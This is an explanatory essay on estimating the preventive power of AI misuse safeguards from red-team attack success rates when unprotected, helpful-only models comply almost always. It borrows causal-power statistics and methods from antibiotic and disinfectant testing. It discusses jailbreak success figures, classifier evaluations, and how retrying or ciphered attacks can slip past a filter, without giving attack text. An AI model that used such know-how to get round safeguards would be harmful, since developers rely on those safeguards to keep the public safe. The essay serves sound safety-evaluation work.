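# Estimating how well AI safeguards prevent misuse when unprotected models almost always comply

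## What is being measured, and what does it mean for attack success to be at its ceiling?

Safeguards are measures that developers of large AI models take against misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for instance by writing malicious software or planning a biological attack. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate programs that scan a model's input and output text and block what they flag. Bans shut out accounts with a record of suspicious use. Large developers combine these safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice that preceded the release of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, describes combining trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection of abuse.

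Developers test whether a safeguard works by having a red team, which is a group of people or a set of programs, attack it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists several ways to arrange this, including in-house safety teams, outside red teams and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtained the harmful output under stated conditions. Those conditions include the choice of requests, the number of tries for each, and how much the attackers know about the safeguard. A judge, who may be a human expert or another AI model, decides whether each answer counts as harmful output.

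### An invented evaluation

Suppose a developer writes 100 requests for dangerous help and sends each to two versions of the same model. One is a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer every request, however harmful. The other has the safeguard being tested. The red team uses the same attack on both, and the same judge grades all 200 answers. The helpful-only model gives the harmful output for all 100 requests, while the protected model gives it for 8.

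The baseline is the attack success rate without the safeguard, here 100%. The guarded rate is the attack success rate with the safeguard, here 8%. If the two versions differ only in the safeguard, it accounts for the drop of 92 percentage points.

What counts as "without the safeguard" depends on which safeguard the developer wants to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. These tests ran on the model alone, with the production classifiers off. Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks in the high-risk biology category, so about 2.7% succeeded. That 2.7% is the success rate with the safeguard in place if the safeguard being studied is refusal training, but it would be the baseline, and a very low one, if the classifiers were being studied. The baseline reaches 100% only if the evaluator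 has removed every safeguard and the model is capable enough to answer the requests.

### Why unprotected models reach the ceiling

An attack's success rate is at its ceiling when it is 100%, or so close that it cannot measurably rise. An attack succeeds only if the model is willing to answer and knows enough to give a useful answer. Helpful-only training is meant to make the model willing, although some models trained this way still refuse occasionally. It does not add the needed knowledge, so a model that complies can still give a useless answer.

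More capable models give more useful help when they comply. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared safeguarded and modified versions of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on biochemical and cyber tasks. They found that the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions grew with model size. A small model without safeguards will try to help but often fail, so removing its safeguards adds less dangerous capability than removing those of a large model.

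Frontier models now reach the maximum score on some tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test under Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes cyber safeguards for approved defenders.

However, whether attack success is at its ceiling depends on both the model and the task. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself. The model was presumably willing, but it fell well short of the capability needed for an autonomous operation. The same model can be at its ceiling when the judge scores only compliance and far below it when the judge scores whether the result would work, so a baseline of 100% means little without knowing what the judge scored.

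### A hundred out of a hundred is still a sample

It is tempting to read 100 of 100 as proof that the unprotected model always complies. Strictly, it is proof only that the model complied 100 times. Let p be the true success rate over all requests of this kind. If the requests are independent draws, the chance of 100 successes in a row is p multiplied by itself 100 times. To find the lowest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

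p^100 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970

The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 97%. For a model with a true success rate below that, the chance that every attempt succeeds is less than one in twenty. The bound tightens as the sample grows, from 90.5% for 30 successes out of 30 to 99.7% for 1,000 out of 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. A hundred rewordings of a single request carry much less information than a hundred different requests. If the developer has already dropped every request that the unprotected model failed on, the baseline will be 100% by construction. When the sampling is sound, though, the baseline in the invented evaluation is known more precisely than the guarded rate. The 8 successes in the guarded arm are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 4% to about 15%.

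### Three conditions that share a name

Evaluators call a test "saturated" when its scores have reached either end of the scale. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes Astra's robustness as saturated on one family of attacks because the model withstood 99.99% of them. Attack success is therefore at its floor, a rate at or so near 0% that it cannot measurably fall. OpenAI also suggests in the card that a multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how could be saturated because models score so high on it. Evaluators of safeguards therefore need to specify which arm is saturated and at which end of the scale.

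| Condition | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | What becomes hard to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at ceiling | 100 of 100 | 8 of 100 | Anything that would make the unprotected model even easier to misuse |
| Guarded rate also at ceiling | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Any hindrance to attackers that falls short of stopping them |
| Guarded rate at floor | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | How rare the remaining successes are |

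The baseline is at the ceiling in every row, because this can happen alone, as in the invented evaluation, or together with either of the other conditions. Someone told only that "the evaluation was saturated" cannot tell whether the safeguard stopped nearly everything or nothing.

### Why one rate is not enough

Without the baseline, the guarded rate of 8% in the invented evaluation doesn't show how much the safeguard helped. If the unprotected model would have succeeded in all 100 attempts, the safeguard stopped 92 attacks, but it stopped only 2 if that model would have succeeded just 10 times, perhaps because it knew too little chemistry.

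The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls on developers to publish both kinds of result so that policymakers can make informed decisions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI. They use "pre-mitigation" for evaluations of the model before any safety measures are added and "post-mitigation" for evaluations with those measures in place. They point out that a model may look safe after mitigation only because it is not capable, in which case the result doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold for a more capable successor. If a developer publishes only a good post-mitigation result, the public also can't judge how much harm would follow if attackers got round the safeguards, retrained the model or stole its weights (the numbers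 that make up the trained model).

Bowen and colleagues, for example, examined four models then in use. Developers of closed models don't release the unprotected versions, so the researchers used scores on WMDP-Chem as a proxy for how those versions would perform. WMDP-Chem is a set of questions that measure knowledge relevant to chemical weapons but are harmless enough that models don't refuse to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. To test the models with their safeguards in place, the researchers rewrote questions from the set as requests a weapon-builder might make and measured how often the models complied. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the requests, and each of the other three complied with fewer than 15%.

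The comparison between the two OpenAI models is the most useful because they know about the same amount of chemistry, yet GPT-4o complied more than three times as often, so the difference probably lies in the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which they acknowledge are arbitrary. Only GPT-4o exceeded both.

The exercise could not supply a baseline like the one in the invented evaluation, because the share of exam questions a model answers correctly is not the share of dangerous requests it would fulfil without safeguards. An unprotected o1 might have fulfilled all of the dangerous requests or considerably fewer, and how much o1's safeguards prevented depends on that number. The exam score is good enough to rank models by knowledge, but it cannot be put into a ratio with the compliance rate.

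### What developers report in 2026

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field, few companies reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but it did not define the term or give post-mitigation results. Google had reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Among developers that release model weights, Meta offered one general sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Alibaba reported basic post-mitigation tests, and DeepSeek reported nothing for R1.

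*STREAM (ChemBio)*, an August 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to say whether their testers tried to get past active safeguards. If the testers instead used versions with the safeguards removed, the developer must label those versions and show their results next to those of the safeguarded model. This is helpful, but a developer whose red team did attack the live safeguards can meet the requirement without showing an unprotected baseline.

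The system cards of 2026 are better than those that Bowen and colleagues criticised, at least on capability. In May, Anthropic reported cyber results for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. The model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most tests without them, and about level with it when they were on. For the influence-campaign test of Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version performed weakly and the fully trained model refused. The weak result considerably changes how the refusals should be interpreted, because although they are real, the model could not yet have run the operation even if it had complied.

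OpenAI uses several substitutes for a full unprotected arm in the Astra card. For the most advanced biological design tasks, it reports scores from a helpful-only model. For less advanced ones, it reports a "refusal-adjusted" score, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises Astra's score on the test of laboratory know-how from 63.33% to 90.00%. The adjustment assumes a baseline at the ceiling for each refused question, so it gives a sensible upper bound on capability but a poor estimate of what the model would have done. Removing refusals can also change the model in other ways. On one protein-prediction task, the helpful-only model scored 0.35, below the ordinary Astra's 0.40.

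For jailbreaks, OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessors. Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, so about 94% of the attacks worked on Sol. That success rate is near the ceiling, but OpenAI had attacker programs write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. It warns that the older models' low refusal rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Sol also has its own refusal training. The two figures are good evidence that Astra resists these particular attacks much better than Sol does, but they don't show how a helpful-only Astra would have responded to the same prompts.

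The closest result in the card to the invented evaluation comes from a test of whether OpenAI's safeguards were obstructing legitimate security work. OpenAI ran Astra on the same tasks under standard access and under Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the safeguards. On tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue keeps some protections, so a wholly unprotected Astra might score higher still. The test also measures task completion rather than the success of a determined attacker.

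### The puzzle

A test can't show whether an intervention raises a score if the comparison group is already at the ceiling. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new jailbreak makes models more compliant and tries it on the helpful-only model from the invented evaluation. The model answers 100 of 100 requests both with and without the jailbreak. The result would be the same whether the jailbreak was extremely powerful or worthless. This is why evaluators retire tests once every model scores near the top.

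In the safeguard evaluation, too, 100 of 100 attacks succeed in the comparison arm, while 8 of 100 succeed in the other arm. A safeguard is supposed to lower the success rate, and a rate of 100% has the most room to fall, so a ceiling may not spoil a test of prevention as it spoils a test of causation. Still, an evaluator who has learned to distrust saturated tests might conclude that the 8 of 100 is uninformative, and that nobody can estimate the safeguard's preventive power, which is the probability that it stops an attack that would otherwise succeed.

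## Does a saturated baseline make the preventive effect impossible to estimate?

An evaluator can still estimate the preventive effect when the baseline is saturated. If 100 of 100 attacks succeed without a safeguard and 8 of 100 succeed with it, the safeguard stops an estimated 92% or so of the attacks that would otherwise work. This estimate depends on assumptions about the test, but a baseline of 50% would require the same assumptions and at least one more. A saturated baseline only prevents evaluators from testing whether something raises the success rate, because the rate is already at its maximum.

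### Three ways to compare two rates

Write b for the baseline and g for the guarded rate, both as proportions between 0 and 1. Evaluators commonly compare them in three ways:

- The simple difference, b − g, is the drop in the share of attacks that succeed.
- The relative reduction, (b − g)/b, is the same drop as a share of the baseline. It equals 1 − g/b.
- The odds ratio divides the odds of success with the safeguard, g/(1 − g), by the odds without it, b/(1 − b). Odds are the number of successes per failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4.

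The table keeps the guarded rate at 8% while the baseline rises to the ceiling.

| Baseline b | Simple difference | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.911 | 0.0097 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.919 | 0.00088 |
| 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.000087 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | undefined |

As the baseline approaches 1, the difference and the relative reduction converge to 0.92. The odds ratio shrinks towards zero, and at a baseline of 1 it is undefined because calculating the baseline odds requires dividing by zero. It would also shrink towards zero if the guarded rate were 80%, so near the ceiling it is a poor guide to whether a safeguard works well.

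Statisticians often avoid the zero by adding half a count to every cell of the results table. In the invented evaluation, this gives an odds ratio of about 0.00046. With 1,000 attempts in each arm and the same two rates, it gives about 0.000044, about a tenth as large, although the safeguard has not changed. An evaluator who uses logistic regression, or other software that works in odds, may therefore get an error or an absurd number from good data. This problem is specific to the odds ratio, and the relative reduction can still be calculated.

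### Why a ceiling matters in one direction only

The psychologist Patricia Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, gives an example of an uninformative test. She suspected that certain foods gave her hives, so a doctor made a grid of scratches on her back and put a different food on each. Hives broke out at every spot, but scratches without food also raised hives because Cheng was allergic to scratches. The doctor could therefore conclude nothing about the foods.

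In the other example, which is hypothetical, an assistant tests a headache drug by randomly assigning people to the drug or a placebo, and reports that the groups did not differ. Nobody in either group had a headache to begin with, so the trial cannot show whether the drug relieves headaches.

No food could make the hives more frequent, because they always appeared even without it, and no drug could make the headaches rarer, because they never appeared without it. A safeguard evaluation with a baseline of 100% is instead like a trial in which every patient on the placebo has a headache, which is what a researcher testing a headache drug would want.

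Cheng expresses this algebraically using causal power, the probability that a cause produces or prevents an effect when the cause is present. An observer sees only how often the effect occurs and has to infer the power from that.

Generative power is the power to produce an effect. Take a jailbreak, and let u be the success rate of plainly worded requests, j the success rate of the same requests with the jailbreak, and q the jailbreak's generative power. A request with the jailbreak can succeed because of the jailbreak, or because the model would have complied anyway, or for both reasons at once. If the two causes act independently, the probability of success is the sum of their probabilities minus the overlap:

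j = q + u − q × u

Subtracting u from both sides gives j − u = q × (1 − u), and therefore:

q = (j − u) / (1 − u)

The denominator of q, 1 − u, is the share of requests that fail without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak can only convert those. If plain requests succeed 20% of the time (u = 0.2) and jailbroken ones 60% (j = 0.6), then q is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so the jailbreak converts half of the failures. If plain requests always succeed, u and j are both 1 and q is 0/0, so every value of q from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

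Preventive power works the other way. Let p be the probability that the safeguard stops an attack that would otherwise succeed. With the safeguard in place, an attack succeeds only if it would have succeeded anyway *and* the safeguard fails to stop it. If these two events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

g = b × (1 − p)

Dividing by b and rearranging gives:

p = 1 − g/b

This is the relative reduction. When b is 1, the formula becomes p = 1 − g, which is 0.92 for the invented evaluation. The formula fails if no attack succeeds without the safeguard, because b and g are then both 0 and p is 0/0, as in the headache trial without headaches.

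Cheng describes a baseline near 1 as the optimal situation for judging a preventive cause, because the simple difference equals the preventive power at a baseline of 1 and understates it at any lower baseline. Cheng, Novick and colleagues, in *Explaining Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning*, point out that preventing an effect is equivalent to generating its absence, so the formulas for preventive and generative power are the same once the effect is swapped for its absence. If attacks on an unprotected model almost always succeed, their failure rate starts near 0, and a safeguard has almost the full range in which to raise it.

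### The same safeguard at two baselines

Suppose a developer puts the same safeguard on two models. Without the safeguard, the larger model answers every dangerous request, and the smaller one, which knows less, gives a useful answer to half. With it, attacks succeed 8% of the time on the larger model and 4% on the smaller.

| | Baseline | Guarded rate | Simple difference | Preventive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
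| Larger model | 100% | 8% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Smaller model | 50% | 4% | 0.46 | 0.92 |

On both models, the safeguard let through 8 in every 100 attacks that would have worked without it, but the difference in success rates makes it look half as good on the smaller model. The difference also gives an impossible prediction, since subtracting the same 92 points from the smaller model's baseline leaves a success rate of minus 42%.

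Cheng and colleagues discuss an experiment about medicines that illustrates the same point, from Buehner, Cheng and Clifford's *From Covariation to Causation* (2003), which shares its main title with Cheng's article. College students saw drawings of patients who had or had not received a medicine, and judged how it affected headaches. For one medicine, every untreated patient had a headache and half of the treated patients did. For another, half of the untreated patients had one and none of the treated patients did. Both medicines lowered the headache rate by 50 percentage points.

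Most students estimated that the first medicine would relieve about 50 of 100 headache sufferers and that the second would relieve all 100. The formula for preventive power gives the same answers, 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the first and 1 − 0/0.5 = 1 for the second. The students could estimate the first medicine's effect even though the headache rate in its untreated group was at the ceiling of 100%.

Cheng and colleagues then suppose that both drawings show the same medicine and that its "strength" is the constant drop of 50 points. The medicine would have to relieve half of the sufferers where everybody had a headache and all of them where only half did. But a pill's effect on one patient cannot depend on how many other patients have headaches. The same is true of a classifier that screens one request at a time, which is a good reason to expect its preventive power to carry over between models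 better than a difference in rates would.

Wu and Cheng (1999), in *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association*, tested whether people without training in experimental design recognise two limits on causal tests. The familiar limit is that a test of whether something produces an effect needs the effect to be absent at least some of the time without the candidate cause. The other, which experimenters follow but rarely state, is that a test of prevention needs the effect to occur at least some of the time without the candidate. Participants reasoned in line with both limits. When an effect always occurred, with or without the candidate, they concluded that the candidate did not prevent it but left open whether it produced it. When the effect never occurred, they concluded that the candidate did not produce it but left open whether it prevented it.

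In earlier studies that Cheng reviews, participants who faced a ceiling said they were uncertain when they had that option. Participants without that option gave ratings about midway between "cause" and "not a cause". An average of such ratings would look like evidence of a moderate effect, even though the participants could not tell whether there was any effect.

### What the helpful-only model can and cannot measure

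The helpful-only model is useless for measuring an attack and ideal for measuring a safeguard. Suppose the red team in the invented evaluation sends every request in two forms, one plainly worded and one wrapped in a jailbreak, to both versions of the model, with these results:

| | Plain requests | Requests with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 100% succeed | 100% succeed |
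| With the safeguard | 1% succeed | 40% succeed |

Comparing the rates within each column gives the safeguard's preventive power, which is 0.99 against plain requests and 0.60 against the jailbreak. Comparing them within each row gives the jailbreak's generative power, which is undefined (0/0) on the helpful-only model and (0.40 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.39, on the protected model. To find out which attacks are strong, the red team therefore has to test them on a model that can still refuse.

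An estimate of preventive power applies only to the set of attacks used to measure it. A baseline of 100% does not show that those attacks were good, because a model that never refuses also complies with polite requests. A developer whose red team sent only plain requests could correctly report a preventive power of 99%, and a reader who knew only the two rates could not tell that a working jailbreak existed.

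### How precise the estimate is

Most of the uncertainty comes from the guarded arm, which had 8 successes in a sample of 100. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% interval for the true success rate, called exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them. The lower limit, 3.5%, is the rate at which 8 or more successes in 100 would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit, 15.2%, is the rate at which 8 or fewer would. With a baseline of exactly 1, the interval for preventive power is 84.8% to 96.5%.

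The 100 successes in a row are consistent with a true baseline as low as about 97%. Using 0.97 instead of 1 in the formula changes the estimate only from 92% to 91.8%. Uncertainty in the guarded rate matters more, since it could lower the estimate by seven points or raise it by more than four.

A lower baseline would make the estimate less precise. Suppose the red team ran 100 attempts per arm on the smaller model and saw 50 successes without the safeguard and 4 with it. By the usual large-sample approximation for a ratio of two rates, the 95% interval for preventive power would run from 79% to 97%, compared with 84% to 96% for the larger model. About half of the attacks on the smaller model would have failed even without the safeguard, so its effect could not be observed on them.

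### The estimator applied to Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on input and output classifiers trained with synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% of the attacks succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The simple difference is 81.6 points. The preventive power is:

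1 − 0.044/0.86 ≈ 0.949

The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have got through without them.

The baseline here is high but not saturated, because the comparison model already had refusal training and withstood 14% of the attacks. The 94.9% figure therefore measures only what the classifiers add to a model that sometimes refuses. Measuring Anthropic's safeguards as a whole would require a helpful-only model as the control. If a helpful-only version had answered all the prompts, the preventive power of refusal training and classifiers together would be 1 − 0.044, or 95.6%. Refusal training would have stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers 94.9% of the rest.

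The formula also works on figures that a developer collected for another purpose. In OpenAI's exploit-writing test, the safeguards that Daybreak Blue relaxes prevented about 97% (1 − 0.024/0.92) of the tasks that Astra would otherwise have completed. The figure for determined attackers would probably be lower.

No published safeguard evaluation appears to use Cheng's estimator by name. Developers usually report the two rates, or only the guarded one, without doing the division. Other fields routinely use the same calculation under names such as vaccine efficacy and, in insecticide testing, Abbott's formula.

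### How many attacks did the safeguard actually stop?

A drop in the success rate is a net figure. It could in principle hide attacks that succeeded *because* of the safeguard, for instance if an added safety instruction confused the model about what it should refuse. Every attack attempt belongs to one of four kinds, according to what would happen to it in each arm:

| Kind of attempt | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
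|---|---|---|
| Prevented | succeeds | fails |
| Unstopped | succeeds | succeeds |
| Futile | fails | fails |
| Backfired | fails | succeeds |

No evaluator can observe the kind directly, because each attempt runs in one arm or the other. The two rates still limit how common each kind can be. The baseline is the share of prevented attempts plus the share of unstopped ones. The guarded rate is the share of unstopped attempts plus the share that backfired. Subtracting one from the other gives:

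prevented = b − g + backfired

The share that backfired is at least zero and cannot exceed either g or 1 − b, the share of attempts that fail without the safeguard. So the prevented share lies between b − g and the smaller of b and 1 − g. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds of this kind in 2000 and showed that experimental data alone cannot narrow them.

If 90% of attempts succeed without the safeguard and 30% succeed with it, the safeguard stopped between 60% and 70% of all attempts. If the baseline is 100% and the guarded rate is still 30%, it stopped exactly 70%. No attempt fails without the safeguard in that case, so the safeguard cannot have caused any to succeed. Every attack in the guarded arm would have succeeded unprotected, even though nobody ran it that way, so each failure there is an attack that the safeguard stopped.

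When the baseline attack success rate is below 100%, Cheng's formula gives the bottom of the range of possible preventive effects. If attacks succeed 90% of the time without the safeguard and 30% with it, the safeguard could have stopped between 67% and 78% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the formula gives 67%. It assumes that the safeguard never backfired by making an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. For Constitutional Classifiers, the range is 94.9% to 100%. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to backfire often enough to reach the high end, so the low end is the better estimate, but this judgment comes from knowing how filters work, not from the two rates.

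If the true baseline were 0.97 instead of 1, a guarded rate of 0.08 would put the prevented share between 89% and 92%. That range is still narrower than the sampling error in the guarded arm.

### The assumptions, by name

Cheng and colleagues list the assumptions behind causal power. Applied to a safeguard evaluation, they are:

- **No confounding.** Apart from the safeguard, the attacks in the two arms are equally likely to succeed.
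- **Independent influence.** The safeguard's chance of stopping an attack does not depend on what would have made the attack succeed.
- **No hidden preventive causes.** Nothing unobserved in the background also stops attacks.
- **Stable power.** The safeguard's power does not change with how often it or the other causes are present.
- **No uncaused successes.** An attack succeeds only if something makes it succeed.

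Evaluators do not need to know why the unprotected model complies, or to measure each reason separately. In *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, Clark Glymour (1998) shows that the formula for preventive power holds even when other causes of the effect are unrecorded, provided they occur independently of the preventive cause. Hidden preventive causes are a bigger problem, at least for measuring attacks, because they make the estimate of generative power too low (Novick and Cheng, 2004). A jailbreak tested on a model with an unnoticed filter will therefore look weaker than it is.

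A saturated baseline rules out hidden preventers in the unprotected arm, since nothing there stops any attack. The other assumptions depend on how the red team chose and ran its attacks, and several of them are harder to justify under red-team conditions.

### The dispute over causal power

Cheng offered causal power as a theory of how people reason, in which they implicitly follow a qualitative version of the mathematics without knowing the equations. Psychologists have argued over whether experiments support this theory. Buehner and colleagues separate that dispute from the status of the formula itself. They report that most researchers in the area accept causal power as a normative account, meaning an account of how one *should* infer causes, while critics such as Klaus Lober and David Shanks doubt that people actually infer causes that way. Cheng is one of the three authors, so this is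 a partisan description of the field. Still, a safeguard evaluator can check the derivation directly, and its validity doesn't depend on how people actually reason.

In 2005, the psychologists Christian Luhmann and Woo-kyoung Ahn raised an objection that bears more directly on the estimator. They argued that in a deterministic world, the assumptions rule out a power between 0 and 1. If no hidden cause prevents the effect and the candidate cause doesn't have to combine with a missing factor, then a cause that works at all should work every time. A measured power of 0.92 would then indicate incomplete knowledge. They also considered the assumptions unrealistic and complained that nobody had validated them individually.

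Cheng and Novick reply with an example about beetles in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning*, published the same year. Dried orange peel always repels beetles and no other peel does, but a person who does not know this guesses that citrus peel repels them. The person tests dried peels from three oranges, three lemons and three apples. Three of the six citrus peels repel beetles and none of the apple peels do, so the power of citrus peel is calculated as 0.5. The value is intermediate because "citrus" is too broad a category, even though the world in the example is deterministic and every assumption holds.

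Luhmann and Ahn would treat this as confounding, since the real cause, orange peel, occurs more often where citrus peel is present. Cheng and Novick reply that oranges are a kind of citrus fruit, not a rival cause as garlic or catnip would be. Every category contains narrower ones, so a person who had to rule them all out first could never infer a cause. On whether the assumptions are realistic, they regard them as working hypotheses that a reasoner keeps until there is evidence against them. The same formula still gives correct predictions without the assumption of independent influence if the background factors that interact with a cause are equally common in the old and new settings.

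Luhmann and Ahn answered that the figure of 0.5 would change with the proportion of oranges among the citrus fruits. Cheng and Novick agree, but they claim only that the inference is valid, not that every conclusion it reaches is true. They welcome a failed prediction as a step towards a better description of the cause.

For a safeguard evaluator, Cheng and Novick have the better argument about whether 0.92 is a legitimate estimate, because it correctly describes the tested attacks whether or not the world is deterministic. But the point about the oranges limits how evaluators can use the number. Suppose a classifier catches every attack in English and misses every attack in cipher. A test with 92 English attacks and 8 ciphered ones gives a preventive power of 0.92, while reversing the proportions gives 0.08.

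Glymour describes a related disagreement about where causal power lies. Cheng places it in the cause, here the safeguard, so each attack has a 92% chance of being stopped. Another tradition, which Glymour associates with the statistician Donald Rubin, places it in the individual cases, so 92% of attacks are of a kind the safeguard always stops. Glymour calls the difference "metaphysics, but not just metaphysics", and it affects what happens when attackers retry. Suppose they try each of the 100 attacks ten times. If every try has an independent 8% chance of success, about 57% of the attacks will work at least once (1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57). If the safeguard always stops the same 92 attacks, only 8% will ever work. A red team that tries each attack only once cannot tell these two safeguards apart, however many attacks it sends.

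## What can be learned from tests of antimicrobials, insecticides and vaccines?

Laboratories that test antibiotics, disinfectants, insecticides and vaccines try to saturate their control groups. They want untreated bacteria to grow, unsprayed mosquitoes to live and unvaccinated volunteers in infection trials to fall ill, because a treatment cannot prevent something that was not going to happen. Most of their methods can be applied to safeguards. The most serious objection to measuring prevention from a saturated control also comes from these fields. A vaccine that works well against small doses of a virus can look almost useless against a large one.

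### Growth controls and killing curves

To find out how much of an antibiotic stops a bacterium from growing, a laboratory fills a row of small wells with nutrient broth and adds the drug, usually doubling its concentration from one well to the next. It then adds the same number of bacteria to each well. Another well, the growth control, receives bacteria but no drug. The minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) is the lowest concentration at which the technician sees no growth after incubation.

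EUCAST (2022), the European committee that sets standards for antimicrobial susceptibility tests, accepts a result only if the growth control, which contains bacteria but no drug, shows obvious growth. Without that growth, clear wells could mean either that the drug works or that the bacteria were already dead. In a safeguard evaluation, the helpful-only model serves as this control by showing whether requests are answered when there are no safeguards.

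The MIC does not show whether the drug killed any bacteria, because a clear well can hold live bacteria that the drug has kept from multiplying. To check, the technician spreads samples from the clear wells on drug-free plates and counts the colonies that grow. The minimum bactericidal concentration (MBC) is the lowest concentration that kills at least 99.9% of the bacteria. CLSI's *Methods for Determining Bactericidal Activity of Antimicrobial Agents* (1999), a guideline from an American standards institute, calls the 99.9% threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

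A time-kill assay measures how a drug's effect on bacteria changes over time. The laboratory exposes bacteria to several concentrations of the drug, commonly from a quarter of the MIC to twice the MIC, keeps an untreated culture for comparison, and counts the living cells in each at intervals. Drugs can differ in how their killing depends on concentration, as well as in how much they kill. According to CLSI, aminoglycoside antibiotics kill faster as the concentration rises, up to a maximum, whereas penicillin-type drugs kill fairly slowly and only while their concentration stays above the MIC.

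### One count from a million cells

Suppose a laboratory exposes a million bacteria, in one millilitre of liquid, to a disinfectant for five minutes. It then neutralises the disinfectant, dilutes the liquid tenfold and spreads a tenth of a millilitre on a plate, where 25 colonies grow. Each colony presumably came from one surviving cell. The plate received one hundredth of the original liquid, so about 2,500 cells survived.

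Microbiologists usually report this as a log reduction, the base-10 logarithm of the untreated count divided by the treated count:

log₁₀(1,000,000 / 2,500) = log₁₀(400) ≈ 2.6

A reduction of one log means that a tenth of the cells survived, two logs a hundredth, and three logs a thousandth. The disinfectant in the example killed 99.75%, less than the 99.9% (three logs) that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks of surface disinfectants in its guidance. *Efficacy of detergent-based cleaning methods against coronavirus MHV-A59* uses that guidance as its benchmark.

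Log reduction equals −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is preventive power, so the two measures contain the same information. Log reduction is easier to read when p is close to 1. When a safeguard improves from 99% to 99.9%, its preventive power rises by less than one percentage point, but its log reduction rises from 2 to 3 because it lets through only a tenth as many attacks. The invented safeguard, which cut attack success from 100% to 8%, has a log reduction of about 1.1.

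The right baseline count depends on what the laboratory wants to know. Time-kill assays usually use the starting number of bacteria. In *Sarconesin II, a New Antimicrobial Peptide*, for example, a substance counts as bactericidal if it cuts that number by at least three logs. The coronavirus researchers instead compared each treated surface with an untreated one of the same age, because microbes on a dry surface die even without treatment. If a million fall to 100,000 without treatment and to 1,000 with it, the reduction is three logs from the starting count, but only two of those logs are due to the treatment. A developer who compares a protected model with a baseline from an earlier round of attacks could similarly attribute to the safeguards a drop that would have happened without them.

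### Why the starting number matters

The starting number of microbes limits the reduction a laboratory can measure. In the example above, the most sensitive plate would receive a tenth of a millilitre of undiluted liquid, so a single colony would represent ten cells per millilitre. From a million cells, the largest reduction the laboratory could measure would be log₁₀(1,000,000/10), or five logs. From 10,000 cells, it would be three logs, even if the disinfectant were capable of eight. The coronavirus researchers calculated this limit, which they called the "dynamic range", for every product they tested. They subtracted the logarithm of the smallest detectable amount of virus from the logarithm of the untreated amount.

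The starting number of bacteria can also change the result. CLSI lists it, along with the bacteria's growth phase and the choice of broth, among the technical factors that interfere with measurements of killing. Some bacteria survive because they are persisters, cells that are dormant or dividing slowly when they are exposed to the drug. Persisters usually make up less than 0.1% of the bacteria, so a sample of 100 cells will probably contain none, while a sample of a million may contain several hundred.

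Standards bodies deal with this by fixing the number of bacteria. EUCAST requires 500,000 per millilitre and describes how to check the concentration. Immediately after filling the wells, the technician takes ten microlitres from the growth control, dilutes them in ten millilitres of salt water and spreads a tenth of a millilitre on a plate. If the concentration was right, the plate received about 50 cells, and EUCAST expects between 20 and 80 colonies. Safeguard evaluators have no agreed number or mixture of attacks, so log reductions from different developers are hard to compare.

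### Stopping the agent before counting

*Evaluation of AISI Type 304 stainless steel as a suitable surface material* describes the basic steps of a disinfectant test as preparing the microbes, exposing them to the disinfectant, neutralising or removing it, and counting the survivors. Without neutralisation, the disinfectant would keep killing microbes after the stated exposure time, and traces carried over to the plate could stop survivors from forming colonies. Either error makes the product look more effective than it is.

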